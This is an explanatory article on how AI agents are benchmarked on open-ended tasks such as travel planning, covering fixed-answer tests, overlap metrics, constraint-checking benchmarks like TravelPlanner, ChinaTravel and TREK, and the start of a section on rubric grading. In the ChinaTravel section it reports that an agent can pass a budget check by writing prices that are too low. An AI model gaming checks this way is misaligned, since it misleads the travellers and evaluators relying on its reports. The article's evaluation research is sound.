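# Benchmarking open-ended AI tasks such as travel planning

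## Why fixed-answer tests worked and where a travel request defeats them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. Most of these systems are language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a request. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and customers read them when choosing one.

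For years, most well-known benchmarks were fixed-answer tests, which score an output by matching it to a stored correct answer. This works well for a question like "What is the capital of Portugal?" But people now also ask language models to plan a holiday, compare pushchairs or draft a letter of complaint. These tasks are open-ended, meaning that many outputs would be acceptable, so there is no single correct answer to match against. People often give them to agents, which are language models that act in steps and use tools such as a search engine or a booking system. Travel planning has become a popular test for agents. A computer can check some parts of an itinerary, such as the total price, but only the traveller can judge others, such as whether the days feel rushed.

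### Question, stored answer, matching rule

A fixed-answer test has a set of questions, a stored answer to each one and a matching rule. The model receives only the questions. The matching rule returns 1 if the model's output matches the stored answer and 0 otherwise. Accuracy is the number of 1s divided by the number of questions. The strictest rule, exact match, requires the two texts to be identical. Many tests normalise both texts first, so that "1,200" and "1200" count as the same answer.

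The best-known example is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020. Its questions cover 57 academic and professional subjects. Each question has four options, and the stored answer is a single letter. A model that guesses at random will score about 25%, which provides a baseline for judging other scores.

This suited the models of the time. They could not reliably write a coherent page, but the tester needed only the letter to which the model gave the highest probability. A short program could mark thousands of answers in seconds, with no human graders to disagree with one another. Another laboratory could rerun the same questions under the same settings and expect nearly the same score. The wide range between 25% and 100% also allowed scores to separate weak systems from strong ones.

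By January 2025, most of that room was gone. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, reported that leading models were scoring over 90% on MMLU. The two organizations responded by writing much harder questions but kept the multiple-choice and short-answer design. They intended the exam as "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind".

Exact match also still works when a calculation settles the answer. PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* (2026) has models estimate the taxes and benefits of 100 American households and compares their figures with the output of PolicyEngine's own software. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol led the 46 models on the leaderboard of 30 September 2026, with an exact-match score of 95.0%. Even a score this objective depends on more than the model. PolicyEngine notes that a setting in the harness, the software that gives a model tools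 and runs its steps, forced three Claude models to answer through a tool call, which switched off their extended reasoning.

### What easy questions still reveal

When the best models are this close to full marks, a single accuracy figure shows little about how they differ, and repeated testing shows more. In November 2026 a team at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026, *Humanity's First Exam*). One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in 136 families of four, an original and three close variants, and every model answered every question six times without tools.

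The team then calculated how likely a model is to be right four times out of four. If a model got *c* of its six answers right, that chance is C(*c*,4) / C(6,4), where C(*n*,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. One wrong answer out of six leaves a model with 83% accuracy on that question but lowers its chance of being right four times out of four to 5/15, or 33%. Multiplying the chances for the four questions in a family gives the strictest score, the chance that all 16 answers are right.

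| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 4 tries at a question | Right on all 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The five best models score 96% to 98% on one try and average 85.8% over whole families. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one try and 29.4 points behind on sixteen tries, although 4.4 of those points come from refusals, which count as failures.

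If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors fell at random, its accuracy of 97.8% would produce 16 correct answers in a row only about 70% of the time. It does much better than that because its errors are concentrated in a few questions that it gets wrong almost every time. Across all the models, Kelly and colleagues trace roughly half of the shortfall to questions that a model fails on every run and half to answers that vary from one run to the next. An ordinary accuracy figure combines the two, but the difference matters to users because asking again helps only when the answers vary.

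The team kept a question only if at least one model on a small panel had already failed it, so none of these figures is an error rate for everyday questions. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers involve misreading an image.

The construction of the exam also shows how much work it takes to write questions with a single right answer. Human testers had found 251 of the puzzle families easy, but reviewers then rejected 115 of those because of ambiguous wording, wrong stored answers, variants that changed the logic of the original, or trouble with the automatic grading. Grading also now uses another language model, instead of a plain comparison of characters, to check whether each answer agrees with the stored one. Since nearly half of these elementary puzzles failed a review for clean, gradable answers, a request to plan a family holiday is unlikely to pass one.

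### Five days in Lisbon

Two adults with children aged 4 and 9 might ask a travel agent to plan five days in Lisbon on a budget of 3,000 euros.

A fixed-answer test of this request would store one plan and mark every other plan wrong. Suppose that 5 hotels would suit the family and that any 4 of 12 attractions would fill the days nicely. There are C(12,4) = 495 ways to choose the attractions, so there are 5 × 495 = 2,475 acceptable combinations of hotel and attractions. Four attractions can be visited in 24 orders, and if all of them work, there are 2,475 × 24 = 59,400 acceptable plans, not counting the choice of restaurants and tram rides.

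A planner that always chooses well but has no preference among the good options would match the stored hotel and attractions once in 2,475 attempts, an accuracy of 0.04%. A planner that invents its hotels would score zero. Over a thousand such requests, the expected difference between the two is less than half a mark. MMLU was useful because it separated weak systems from strong ones, and this test does not. Any system that scored well would have to share the author's preferences or have seen the answers.

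The test could store all 2,475 plans, but in practice its author would generate them with a rule instead of typing them out. The same rule could score a response directly, so the list would be redundant.

### Four more breaks in the design

Fixed-answer tests fail for travel requests in five ways. The most visible is that a request has many valid answers, and a longer answer list would fix only that problem. The right plan also depends on who is asking, some of the necessary information comes out only in conversation, the facts change, and one plan can be better than another without either being right or wrong.

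A stored answer is tied to the wording of a request, but a good travel plan depends on who is asking. Two families could send the same sentence about Lisbon and need different plans, because one of the children uses a wheelchair and the parents did not think to mention it. Step-free access is then an implicit need, something the user requires but does not say. It rules out hotels and routes that would suit the other family, and there may be many of these in a city as steep as Lisbon. Such needs are hard for current systems. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a travel benchmark built around 13 types of traveller, each with facilities that the plan must include, and scores agents on nine dimensions. The strongest model, GPT-5.6, met the unstated needs on 46.3% of the tasks that had any, but passed each of the other dimensions at least 86.7% of the time.

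Sometimes the planner could ask for the missing information, such as whether the 3,000 euros include flights. If they do, and flights for four cost 800 euros, the family has 440 euros a day to spend in Lisbon. If they do not, it has 600, which could mean a different class of hotel. The request also leaves out the dates, the departure city and whether the 4-year-old still naps after lunch. A competent human agent would ask about at least some of this before proposing anything. In a fixed-answer test, though, a question scores zero because it does not match the expected answer, while a confident guess has at least a small chance of matching. Benchmarks that score whole dialogues avoid this problem. Qi and colleagues mention one of them, TravelBench, which has a label for requests that lack necessary information.

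Stored answers also go out of date when a restaurant closes or a museum changes its hours, and the test then penalises systems that have current information. AI systems often miss such changes too. In February and March 2026, the *LLM Local Search Benchmark*, from a company called VOYGR, tested assistants from four providers in seven configurations, with and without web search. One prompt asked for help with booking a table at Proper, a restaurant in Buenos Aires that had closed permanently. All seven configurations gave booking advice. A test that used the old booking instructions as its correct answer would have given all seven full marks, and zero to any assistant that noticed the closure.

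In *EVERYDAY BENCH*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) rechecked one set of finished outputs against the live web 30 days later and found that the mean score had dropped from 68.98% to 61.42%. The usual way to prevent this is a sandbox, a closed, frozen copy of the data and tools that a task needs, which is the same for every system tested. In a sandbox the museum's hours never change, and scores from different months stay comparable. However, the test no longer covers whether a system can find out what is true today.

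Finally, some plans are better than others. The budget is a hard constraint that a plan either meets or breaks, while a relaxed pace is a soft preference that a plan can satisfy to varying degrees. Exact match gives the same zero to a plan that runs 20 euros over budget and to one built around a hotel that does not exist. It also cannot distinguish a pleasant valid plan from an exhausting one.

Partial success is common. VOYGR asked for affordable rooftop bars in Gangnam, a district of Seoul, and every assistant named real venues, but half of those venues were champagne lounges with 30-dollar cocktails. Neither "right" nor "wrong" describes Claude's answer very well, since with web search on it scored 99% for the accuracy of its places but 12 points out of 30 for fit with the request. No provider scored higher than 12 for fit.

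### Overlap with a reference text

An older approach still compares the output with a stored answer but gives partial credit for overlap. BLEU, developed for machine translation, and ROUGE, developed for summarization, both count the words and short runs of words that the two texts share. This is reasonable for translation, because two good translations of a sentence tend to use many of the same words.

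Two good holidays need not have much in common. Let the reference contain this line:

> On Tuesday morning visit the museum, then take the train to Belém for lunch.

One system repeats the reference sentence but writes "Monday" instead of "Tuesday". It shares 13 of its 14 words with the reference, an overlap of 93%, but if the museum is closed on Mondays, the family can't get in. Another system writes "Spend Wednesday at the castle and eat nearby before the children tire". This may be an excellent plan, but the two uses of "the" are the only words it shares with the reference, 2 out of 12.

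Counting longer runs of words changes the scores but not which sentence scores best. A measure that compares meanings instead of words would handle paraphrases better, but the sentences about Monday and Tuesday are also very close in meaning, and the measure has to tell them apart. Using more reference plans helps only slightly, because ten would cover 0.4% of the 2,475 acceptable choices.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniBench*, point out that a human-written reference answer may be incomplete, especially for a long response, so an output can lose marks for including something true and useful that the reference omits. Their benchmark consists mostly of open-ended questions that people had asked on Chinese websites and apps. For part of the scoring, they split a reference answer into separate points and have a language model check each one. They found yes-or-no judgments too rigid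 even for single points, because responses were often partly right, and moved to graded scales. For qualities such as practicality, they replaced exhaustive lists of points with a rubric, which keeps very little of the stored answer. A rubric is a written list of criteria, often weighted, that a person or a model uses to grade an output.

### Keeping the stored answer by shrinking the task

Other researchers kept the stored answer and changed the task so that it had only one solution. *NATURAL PLAN* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) does this for trips, meetings and calendars, with 3,600 tasks in all. Each trip-planning task gives between 3 and 10 European cities, the number of days in each, and the pairs of cities with direct flights. The benchmark then adds constraints until a single solution remains.

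In one example, a traveller has 14 days for London (4 days), Bucharest (5 days) and Reykjavik (7 days). The only direct flights are between London and each of the other two cities, so London has to come in the middle. The stays add up to 16 days, but they fit into 14 because each of the two travel days counts for both cities. The traveller also wants to meet a friend in Bucharest between day 10 and day 14, so Bucharest has to come last. The only solution is Reykjavik on days 1 to 7, London on days 7 to 10 and Bucharest on days 10 to 14. A program extracts the plan from the model's output and checks whether it is identical to the stored solution.

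In 2024 the benchmark separated models and left room for improvement. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 34.8% of the trip-planning tasks, GPT-4 solved 31.1% and GPT-4o solved 3.7%. All five models in the study scored below 5% on trips with ten cities. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), which combines language models with a formal planning language, reports that GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash already saturate the benchmark on their own. The smaller GPT-5-mini solved 2% of the trip-planning tasks on its own, so the tasks can still separate small models from large ones.

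A perfect score would show that a model can keep track of dates and connections, which a planner needs, but it would be limited evidence that the model could handle the Lisbon request. The test trips have no hotels, prices or children. The model also doesn't have to look anything up, because Zheng and colleagues put the flight connections into the prompt to measure planning separately from tool use. The friend in Bucharest is included to rule out an alternative itinerary, whereas a real traveller's wishes usually leave many itineraries possible.

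GAIA and AssistantBench, two benchmarks for web assistants, narrow the task by requiring a short answer that the scoring can compare with a reference. The agent still works on the real web and may need many steps to find that answer. GAIA has 466 such tasks, and its scoring normalises the answers before comparing them. A Lisbon question in the same style might be which museum within a 15-minute walk of a certain hotel admits a 9-year-old free on Sundays. An agent could need a dozen searches to find the museum's name.

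This measures a real skill, since no one can plan a trip without finding such things out. But the agent never has to choose between two good museums or fit one into a day. Using the live web also brings back the problem of changing facts, and Huang and colleagues observe that benchmarks with reference answers or scripted checks often favour relatively stable information for that reason. Prices and availability, which matter most to someone about to book, are among the least stable. None of these benchmarks tests search and planning together, since NATURAL PLAN leaves out the search and GAIA and AssistantBench leave out the planning.

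### What in travel still has a fixed answer

Many questions about any trip have fixed answers, at least on a given date, such as when a museum opens or whether a 4-year-old needs a tram ticket. Fixed-answer tests work for these questions as long as someone keeps the answers current.

VOYGR's *PlaceBench* (November 2026) is a collection of this sort, with 150 everyday questions about real places in 121 cities. It comes with answer keys, the sources behind them and grades for six AI assistants. The sources let a reader check whether a stored answer has gone out of date. VOYGR is building a service that tells developers whether a business exists and is open, so it stands to gain if assistants turn out to be bad at this.

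The company's test from earlier in the year suggests that AI assistants are better at looking up facts than at making choices. With web search on, the four assistants scored between 88.1 and 94.7 out of 100 on requests for details about a place. All four scored lower on requests to explore or discover places, between 70.2 and 86.9. The ranking may not be reliable, because the models are no longer current and the judge, Google's Gemini, was also one of the assistants tested. The gap between the two kinds of request is harder to dismiss because it appears for every provider.

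An assistant can be highly accurate on single facts and still get an itinerary wrong, because a plan contains so many of them. If a five-day Lisbon plan depends on 30 facts and an assistant gets each one right 98% of the time, all 30 will be right in only about 55% of its plans. This assumes that the errors are independent, which may be roughly true, since Kelly and colleagues found that a model's failure on one question only weakly predicted its failure on close variants of it.

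A travel request has no single right plan, but some questions about a plan do have a single right answer, such as whether it costs more than 3,000 euros or whether each museum is open on the day of the visit. A program can answer these for any of the 2,475 plans without a stored copy of any of them. TravelPlanner, a benchmark that Jian Xie and colleagues published in 2024, scores itineraries this way.

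## Checking a plan against its constraints by program

A test that scores itineraries by program stores the conditions a good answer must meet instead of the answer itself. The program needs the plan in a fixed format so that it can find the hotel and the visiting times, and it needs a sandbox in which to look up prices and opening hours. The same few lines of code can then check even plans that the test's designer did not anticipate.

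Checking a plan is also much easier than making one. A person may need an evening to find flights, a hotel and sights that fit the budget, but a computer can add up the cost of the finished plan in a fraction of a second. A short program can therefore grade systems that plan far better than the person who wrote it.

### TravelPlanner and its pass rates

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a sandbox of nearly four million records of American flights, driving distances, restaurants, attractions and places to stay. An agent searches these records with six tools and writes an itinerary of three, five or seven days, covering one, two or three cities. Twenty graduate students wrote a valid plan for each of the benchmark's 1,225 requests, taking about 12 minutes per plan. The team then reset each request's budget based on that plan's cost, which guarantees that every request has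 a solution and that few budgets are generous.

The program tests each plan against up to five hard constraints from the request: total budget, house rules such as "no pets", room type, cuisine and means of transport. It also applies eight "commonsense" constraints that no request mentions:

- Every flight and place must exist in the sandbox.
- No essential item, such as a bed for the night, may be missing.
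- Each day's activities must be in that day's city.
- The order of the cities must make sense.
- No restaurant may appear twice.
- No attraction may appear twice.
- The means of transport must not conflict, as a flight and the traveller's own car would.
- The stay must be at least as long as the minimum number of nights at each lodging.

Three rates summarise the results:

- Constraint pass rate = constraints met, added up over all plans ÷ constraints that apply, added up over all plans
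- Category pass rate = plans that meet every constraint in a category ÷ all plans
- Final pass rate = plans that meet every constraint in both categories ÷ all plans

Suppose that two plans face ten constraints each, and one plan meets all ten while the other meets eight. The constraint pass rate is 18/20, or 90%, but only one of the two plans is sound, so the final pass rate is 50%. In 2024 the gap between these rates was much wider. GPT-4-Turbo, the best model in the study, had these results on the 1,000 test requests:

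| | Agent searches for itself | Information supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense constraints met | 63.3% | 80.6% |
| Plans meeting all commonsense constraints | 2.0% | 15.2% |
| Hard constraints met | 10.5% | 44.3% |
| Plans meeting all hard constraints | 5.5% | 23.1% |
| Final pass rate | 0.6% | 4.4% |

Only 6 plans in 1,000 passed. The right-hand column shows results when the model only had to plan, not search, because its prompt included the destination cities and all the necessary records. It still failed more than 95% of the time. Budgets were a major cause of failure. On the hardest requests, only 25.1% of plans stayed within budget even with the information supplied. A simple program that optimised for cost met all the hard constraints in 31.8% of its plans, a higher rate than GPT-4-Turbo's, but none of its plans met all the commonsense constraints.

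### From 0.6% to 93.9%

Later language models improved on this, though slowly at first. *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview passed 10.0% of the tasks when given all the information it needed. LLM-Modulo, a system in which outside checkers report the errors in a draft and the model tries again, reached 65% with the same model.

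Hao and colleagues used a solver instead of the language model to do the planning. A solver is a program that searches systematically for values that satisfy a set of conditions. The language model turns the request into a list of steps and then into code that states each requirement as a logical condition. Given enough time, the solver will find a plan if one exists, and if none exists it can identify the conditions that conflict. This system passed 93.9% of the test tasks. For an impossible trip from St. Petersburg to Rockford, the solver found no valid flight, and the language model looked up where the traveller could fly instead and suggested another destination.

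Systems can also score well without a solver. *TriFlow* (2025) reports 91.1% on the 180 validation tasks with GPT-4o, using separate stages for retrieval, planning and rule-based repair. But scores still depend heavily on the design of the system. In *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (2026), a repair step that accounted for all the constraints raised the final pass rate, the share of plans that meet every constraint, from 20% to 45%. An earlier version that accounted for only the budget raised it from 25% to 35%, even though the share of commonsense constraints met fell from 88.9% to 81.1%.

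A score of 93.9% shows that a system can satisfy the 13 kinds of constraint in TravelPlanner. Developers know these constraints in advance and can build them into their software, so the score is weaker evidence that the system can plan for a traveller with other requirements.

### ChinaTravel's language for constraints

Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ChinaTravel*, criticize TravelPlanner's limited set of checks. TravelPlanner checks the total budget, but not requests such as "spend at most 1,000 yuan on meals" or "reach Shanghai by 6 p.m. on the second day", although a detailed plan would contain the necessary prices and times. Someone would have to write a check by hand for each new kind of request.

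The designers created a small programming language for writing checks. It has 35 basic functions that read facts from a plan or the sandbox, such as the cost of an activity, the cuisine of a restaurant or the distance between two places. A check combines these functions with arithmetic, comparisons, loops and the words "and", "or" and "not". For example, a check that limits spending on meals to 1,000 goes through the activities, adds up the cost of every breakfast, lunch and dinner, and compares the total with the limit. If a request involves a fact that the sandbox lacks, such as how scenic a route is, the designers add a data field and a function to read it, without changing the rest of the language.

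The team collected 1,154 requests from people in China. One came from two travellers who wanted three days in Wuhan, mainly to see some of its historic areas, and also to try the local food that residents often eat. In simplified form, the check is:

```
sights = the type of every attraction in the plan
meals  = the cuisine of every restaurant in the plan
PASS if sights includes "historic site"
    and meals includes "Hubei cuisine"
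```

The translation into "Hubei cuisine" takes some knowledge, because the request never mentions Hubei, the province around Wuhan. But it loses some of the meaning. One historic site and one Hubei meal in three days are enough to pass, even though the travellers said "mainly", and the restaurant need not be one that residents visit.

An agent can also pass a budget check by writing down prices that are too low, because the spending functions add up the costs written in the plan. Separate checks compare the prices with those in the sandbox, and Shao and colleagues also report a conditional pass rate, which counts a constraint as met only if the whole plan has passed the sandbox checks. In one set-up, 70.6% of GPT-4o's plans for easy requests met everything the traveller had asked for, but none passed all the sandbox checks, so its conditional rate was zero.

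The best system without a symbolic planner passed 2.6% of the 154 human requests in the validation set. The team's system, in which a language model translates the request into the constraint language and a search program builds the plan, passed 37.0%. It passed 45.4% when given correct translations, so translation errors explain only part of the failure. The models often went wrong when a request combined familiar ideas in a new way. Such combinations made up 84% of the cases, and the models got the structure right in only 12% of them, compared with 93% for familiar patterns.

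One solver-based method that had passed 91.7% of the TravelPlanner validation tasks passed 1.3% here. Much of that drop came from the size of the problem. Even with a shortlist of 22 places and one-hour time slots, a two-day trip gave the solver about 600,000 conditions, and it often ran out of time. The language models tested, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, are also well behind current ones.

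### TREK's possible and impossible trips

TREK, Qi and colleagues' benchmark of 13 traveller types, goes furthest in making every part of the score checkable. It has 800 tasks, 533 feasible and 267 provably infeasible. The sandbox contains 212,530 invented flights, hotels, attractions and rental cars in 375 real cities. An agent can make up to 15 searches and must then submit a plan in a fixed format or a refusal.

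The program scores nine dimensions. For each one, the last two columns show how often GPT-5.6, the strongest of the 15 agents tested, fell short of a full score, and the highest such rate for any agent.

| Dimension | Requirement for a full score | GPT-5.6 failed | Worst agent failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested elements | Everything named in the request is there, with lodging for each night away | 12.8% | 78.2% |
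| Real entities | Every flight, hotel, attraction and car exists in the sandbox | 5.1% | 40.0% |
| Implicit needs | Bookings have facilities suited to the type of traveller | 53.7% | 91.2% |
| One-city trips | The plan covers the right city | 0.4% | 25.1% |
| Multi-city trips | The plan covers every requested city | 9.6% | 47.2% |
| Budget | The total at sandbox prices is within budget | 5.3% | 56.7% |
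| Opening hours | Each visit is long enough and falls within opening hours | 5.4% | 64.0% |
| Travel time | The gaps between events on the same day are long enough | 13.3% | 93.8% |
| Feasibility | The agent plans possible trips and correctly refuses impossible ones | 4.4% | 48.0% |

Some of these scores allow partial credit. The budget score is e^(−4x), where *x* is the overspend as a fraction of the budget. If the Lisbon plan ran 20 euros over its 3,000, *x* would be 0.0067 and the score would be 0.97. An invented hotel would reduce the score for real entities to zero. The program can therefore distinguish between two plans that would both score zero under exact match. But the headline figure, the task-perfect rate, counts only plans with full marks on every dimension that applies. Near misses hardly affect this rate, since lowering the threshold from 1.0 to 0.95 would change the result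 of at most one task for any agent.

For travel time, the program calculates the straight-line distance *d* in kilometres and takes the faster of two estimates in minutes:

- By land: 15 + *d*, or 45 if that is greater
- By air: 180 + 60*d*/700

Two places 300 km apart therefore need a gap of at least 206 minutes, because the estimate by air is shorter than the 315 minutes by land. Agents can look up the required gap with a free tool, so they don't have to guess the rule. Qwen3-Next-80B used that tool on 95.6% of the tasks and still failed this dimension more often than any other agent.

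The infeasible tasks fall into three groups of 89. In the first, the traveller insists on a hotel, attraction or car type that does not exist in the sandbox. In the second, no direct flight connects two of the cities, as in a request to fly from Addis Ababa to Fort-de-France. In the third, the budget is below the lowest possible cost of the trip. An agent earns credit for refusing only if it names the right cause, which the program recomputes from the sandbox. GPT-5.6 earned credit on 97.0% of the infeasible tasks and Qwen3-Next-80B on 23.2%. The instructions give the agents a list of the three possible causes, which a customer's impossible request would not include.

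Each feasible task comes with a reference plan and each infeasible task with a reference refusal. All 800 references score a perfect 1.0, so an agent's failure cannot be due to an impossible standard. To achieve this, the team had to relax the rule on visit length so that an hour always counts as long enough, because 26% of the timed visits in the reference plans are shorter than the sandbox recommends. A panel of ten PhD researchers and five people from the travel industry rated the plans for realism and whether a traveller could follow them. The average rating was 4.25 out of 5, and the team revised plans with low or disputed ratings.

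GPT-5.6 produced a perfect plan for 46.2% of the feasible tasks (95% confidence interval 41.9% to 50.4%). Kimi-K2.5 came second with 17.1%, the median agent reached 6.6%, and Amazon's Nova-Pro produced none. The test predates GPT-6.2 Astra and excludes Claude models, which were not available where Qi and colleagues ran it. The team calls the top score a lower bound on what the best systems can do.

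### Implicit needs as a list of facilities

Failing to meet implicit needs was one of the two most common failures for every agent. TREK states the traveller's type, for example "for elderly travelers", but not what that traveller requires. For a disabled traveller, the program's list of hotel facilities contains accessible entrances, ramps or lifts, adapted rooms or bathrooms, and Braille signage.

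The matching rule is lenient because a hotel needs only one facility from the list. A hotel with Braille signs but no ramp would pass for the Lisbon family whose child uses a wheelchair. The agents also get a good deal of help from their instructions, which state that the traveller's type is a requirement, that it affects the score, and that the search tools can filter by facility.

The failure rate is high partly because this dimension combines many small checks. The program scores each combination of traveller type, kind of booking and city. If elderly travellers take a dog to two cities, the program has to check at least a hotel and an attraction in each city for both traveller types, which makes at least eight combinations. An agent that gets each one right 95% of the time would get all eight right only 66% of the time. By comparison, the check for real entities involves no judgement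 about the traveller. The ranking of the nine dimensions by difficulty therefore depends partly on how TREK divides them up.

Qi and colleagues acknowledge two limits. First, TREK tests whether an agent acts on a stated traveller type, and a harder version would have it infer the need from a remark such as "my grandmother struggles with stairs". Second, the team drew up the facility lists itself. Surveys support the general concerns, such as accessibility for people with disabilities, but not the particular items. The team argues that anyone can dispute the lists because they are public and the same for every agent.

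For example, the team's earlier version treated 19 pairs of traveller types as incompatible, including "elderly travelers" with "solo women" and "disabled traveler" with "nightlife enthusiast". When the team audited these pairs against the sandbox, it found thousands of hotels and other bookings that suited both members of each pair. It dropped the list, noting that several pairs were stereotypes. It kept only logical contradictions, such as a solo traveller in a party of four, and the conflict between budget and luxury travel.

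### Nine checks at 95% each

A plan that passes each of nine independent checks 95% of the time passes all nine with probability 0.95⁹, or about 63%. To pass all nine 95% of the time, it would need to pass each one 99.4% of the time. Not counting the need to recognise that the task is solvable, a solvable TREK task involves at most seven of the scored requirements in the table, because a trip has either one city or several. With seven independent checks at 95% each, the chance of passing them all is about 70%.

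Real failures are not independent, and the share of sound plans depends on how they overlap. If no two of the nine kinds of failure ever occurred in the same plan, they would spoil 9 × 5% = 45% of the plans and leave 55% sound. If they always occurred together, 95% would be sound. On TravelPlanner's easy requests with the information supplied, GPT-4-Turbo's pass rates for the eight commonsense constraints and the budget multiply to 4.9%, but its final pass rate was 8.0%, so its failures overlapped somewhat.

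Even when average scores are much higher, most plans can still contain an error. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) asks agents for minute-by-minute schedules with itemised costs in Chinese cities. Code checks 21 points, grouped into eight dimensions of feasibility, and then whether the plan meets all the traveller's personal requirements. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting led with an average feasibility score of 88.5%, met all the personal requirements on 83.3% of tasks, and had a combined score of 85.8%, but only 35.0% of its plans were correct in every respect.

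These figures are to be expected. If each of the eight dimensions had a pass rate of 88.5% and failures were independent, about 31% of the plans (0.885⁸ × 0.833) would be fully correct. A reader who saw only the combined score of 85.8% might think the planner is reliable, but nearly two thirds of its itineraries contain at least one error.

The choice of summary score also matters in TREK. Qi and colleagues sort the dimensions into four groups: satisfying the request, truthfulness, practicability and correct refusal. GPT-5.6 averages 82.2% across the four groups, but its task-perfect rate is 46.2%. DeepSeek-V3.2 has the fifth-best average, helped by scores of 94.6% for truthfulness and 91.0% for refusals. Only 4.9% of its plans for feasible trips are perfect, because it leaves too little time to get from one place to the next.

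The joint rate is the better guide for someone about to book, since one missed connection can ruin an otherwise well-planned trip. The separate rates are more useful to a developer because they show what to fix and still distinguish between weak systems whose joint rates are all close to zero.

Results from the two benchmarks conflict on whether more reasoning helps, but DeepPlanning provides much stronger evidence that it does. Zhang and colleagues tested the same models with reasoning on and off. Turning it on raised the share of fully correct travel plans from 6.7% to 22.7% for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 0.4% to 35.0% for GPT-5.2. In TREK, Kimi-K2-Thinking made fewer perfect plans than Kimi-K2.5 (6.6% against 17.1%), but these are different versions of the model, and Qi and colleagues do not treat the pair as a controlled comparison. The harness may also matter, since TREK allows 15 searches,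 while GPT-5.2 made about 224 tool calls per task in DeepPlanning.

### Turning prose into data

A program cannot check an instruction like "after lunch, stroll over to the castle" against the castle's opening hours until the plan is in a structured form. TravelPlanner and DeepPlanning let agents write their plans in ordinary language and then use another language model to convert them, GPT-4-Turbo for TravelPlanner and Qwen-Plus for DeepPlanning. Qi and colleagues object that this makes a supposedly rule-based score depend on a language model.

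Small conversion errors add up in the same way as planning errors. Suppose an itinerary contains 50 names, times and prices, and the converter copies each one correctly 99% of the time. A flawless plan would be converted without error only 61% of the time. At 99.9% per item, the figure rises to 95%. The converter could also raise the score by accidentally correcting a mistake in the plan, such as a misspelt hotel name.

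TREK and ChinaTravel avoid the converter by having the agent submit structured data itself, so any formatting error counts against the agent. In TREK, a visit without a readable start time counts as a violation, even if a person could work out the time from the rest of the day. Qi and colleagues attribute the low rankings of Nova-Pro and Llama-4-Maverick partly to malformed submissions and to runs that ended without a submission. Penalising formatting errors is fair if the agent has to send its plan to a booking system, but a traveller who only wants to read the plan would hardly notice them.

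### Real places and invented ones

Qi and colleagues invented their flights and hotels because prices, routes and facilities in real listings change and sometimes contradict one another. When that happens, no one can prove that a trip is impossible or that a reference plan is perfect. With invented data the team can prove both, and anyone who rescores the same submission will get the same result.

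However, an agent can lose marks for including real places that are missing from the sandbox. Nova-Pro planned visits to Hagia Sophia on a trip to Istanbul and to the White Tower in Thessaloniki, and the program counted both as invented because neither is in the sandbox. The instructions tell agents to treat the sandbox as the whole world, so this is a failure to follow instructions, but it is weak evidence of whether the agent would invent sights for a real traveller. Qi and colleagues accept this limit and say that their results measure planning in a fixed world, not live booking.

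Other benchmarks use more realistic data. DeepPlanning takes its records from Chinese travel and map services, although its team adjusts them to fit each task. TravelBench, introduced in *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025), stores the responses of real travel tools and replays them, so every agent gets the same information. Any proof that a request is impossible then applies only to the day the team collected the responses.

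The requests can be artificial too. Zhang and colleagues build theirs by adding constraints to a basic trip, and warn that real users may ask for different things. ChinaTravel's 1,154 human requests are better evidence of what users ask for, but the team found them expensive to collect.

### What the rules leave out

A program scores only what someone has encoded, and a rule that suits one traveller can be wrong for another. TravelPlanner fails any plan that visits the same restaurant twice, although a family with a tired 4-year-old may be glad to return to a café they liked. ChinaTravel requires dinner between 17:00 and 20:00, which would rule out many dinners in Lisbon. TREK requires 45 minutes between two museums even if they share a courtyard. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that people differ about common sense and that their rules reflect their own consensus.

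Shao and colleagues can answer part of this criticism, since their language makes it easy to add or change a rule. They also use it to compare plans on some soft preferences, with programs that count attractions or add up travel time. These comparisons make sense only between plans that already meet the hard constraints. They also require a way to measure the preference as a number, which is not obvious for a relaxed pace. Fewer attractions might make a day calmer or duller, and a long tram ride might be the best part of the trip for a 9-year-old.

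In DeepPlanning's published example itinerary, three people take a train at 06:19, check in to their hotel before eight, and visit three places before a birthday dinner at five. The itemised costs add up correctly to 2,923 yuan, but none of the eight feasibility dimensions covers how tired the travellers will be by dinner. Because a feasible plan can exhaust the traveller, *Trip+* (2026) scores the traveller's simulated experience separately.

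Qi and colleagues defend their strict rules by citing evidence that language models are biased and unstable judges. That is a good reason to use a program to check prices, times and whether a hotel exists, but it does not show that the rules cover everything that makes a trip good. The panel of 15 rated only the reference plans. The team has not yet had people rate the agents' plans, so it is unclear how far travellers would agree with TREK's ranking of the agents. Qi and colleagues call a comparison with independent human ratings the most valuable next step.

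## Grading against written criteria with a model as judge

A careful reader can often tell whether a day in Lisbon is too tiring for a 4-year-old, but a short program cannot. To grade such qualities in large numbers of plans, researchers write a rubric and have a language model, called a model judge, check each plan against it. This method covers more of a request than rules do, but the score depends on how the judge reads the plan, so Qi and colleagues used only rules in TREK.

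### From a request to a rubric

EverydayBench, which Huang and colleagues released in November 2026, shows the whole process. Its 77 tasks come from everyday life and work, including shopping, travel and business. Agents work on the live web, choose their own sources and may submit any result that meets the requirements.

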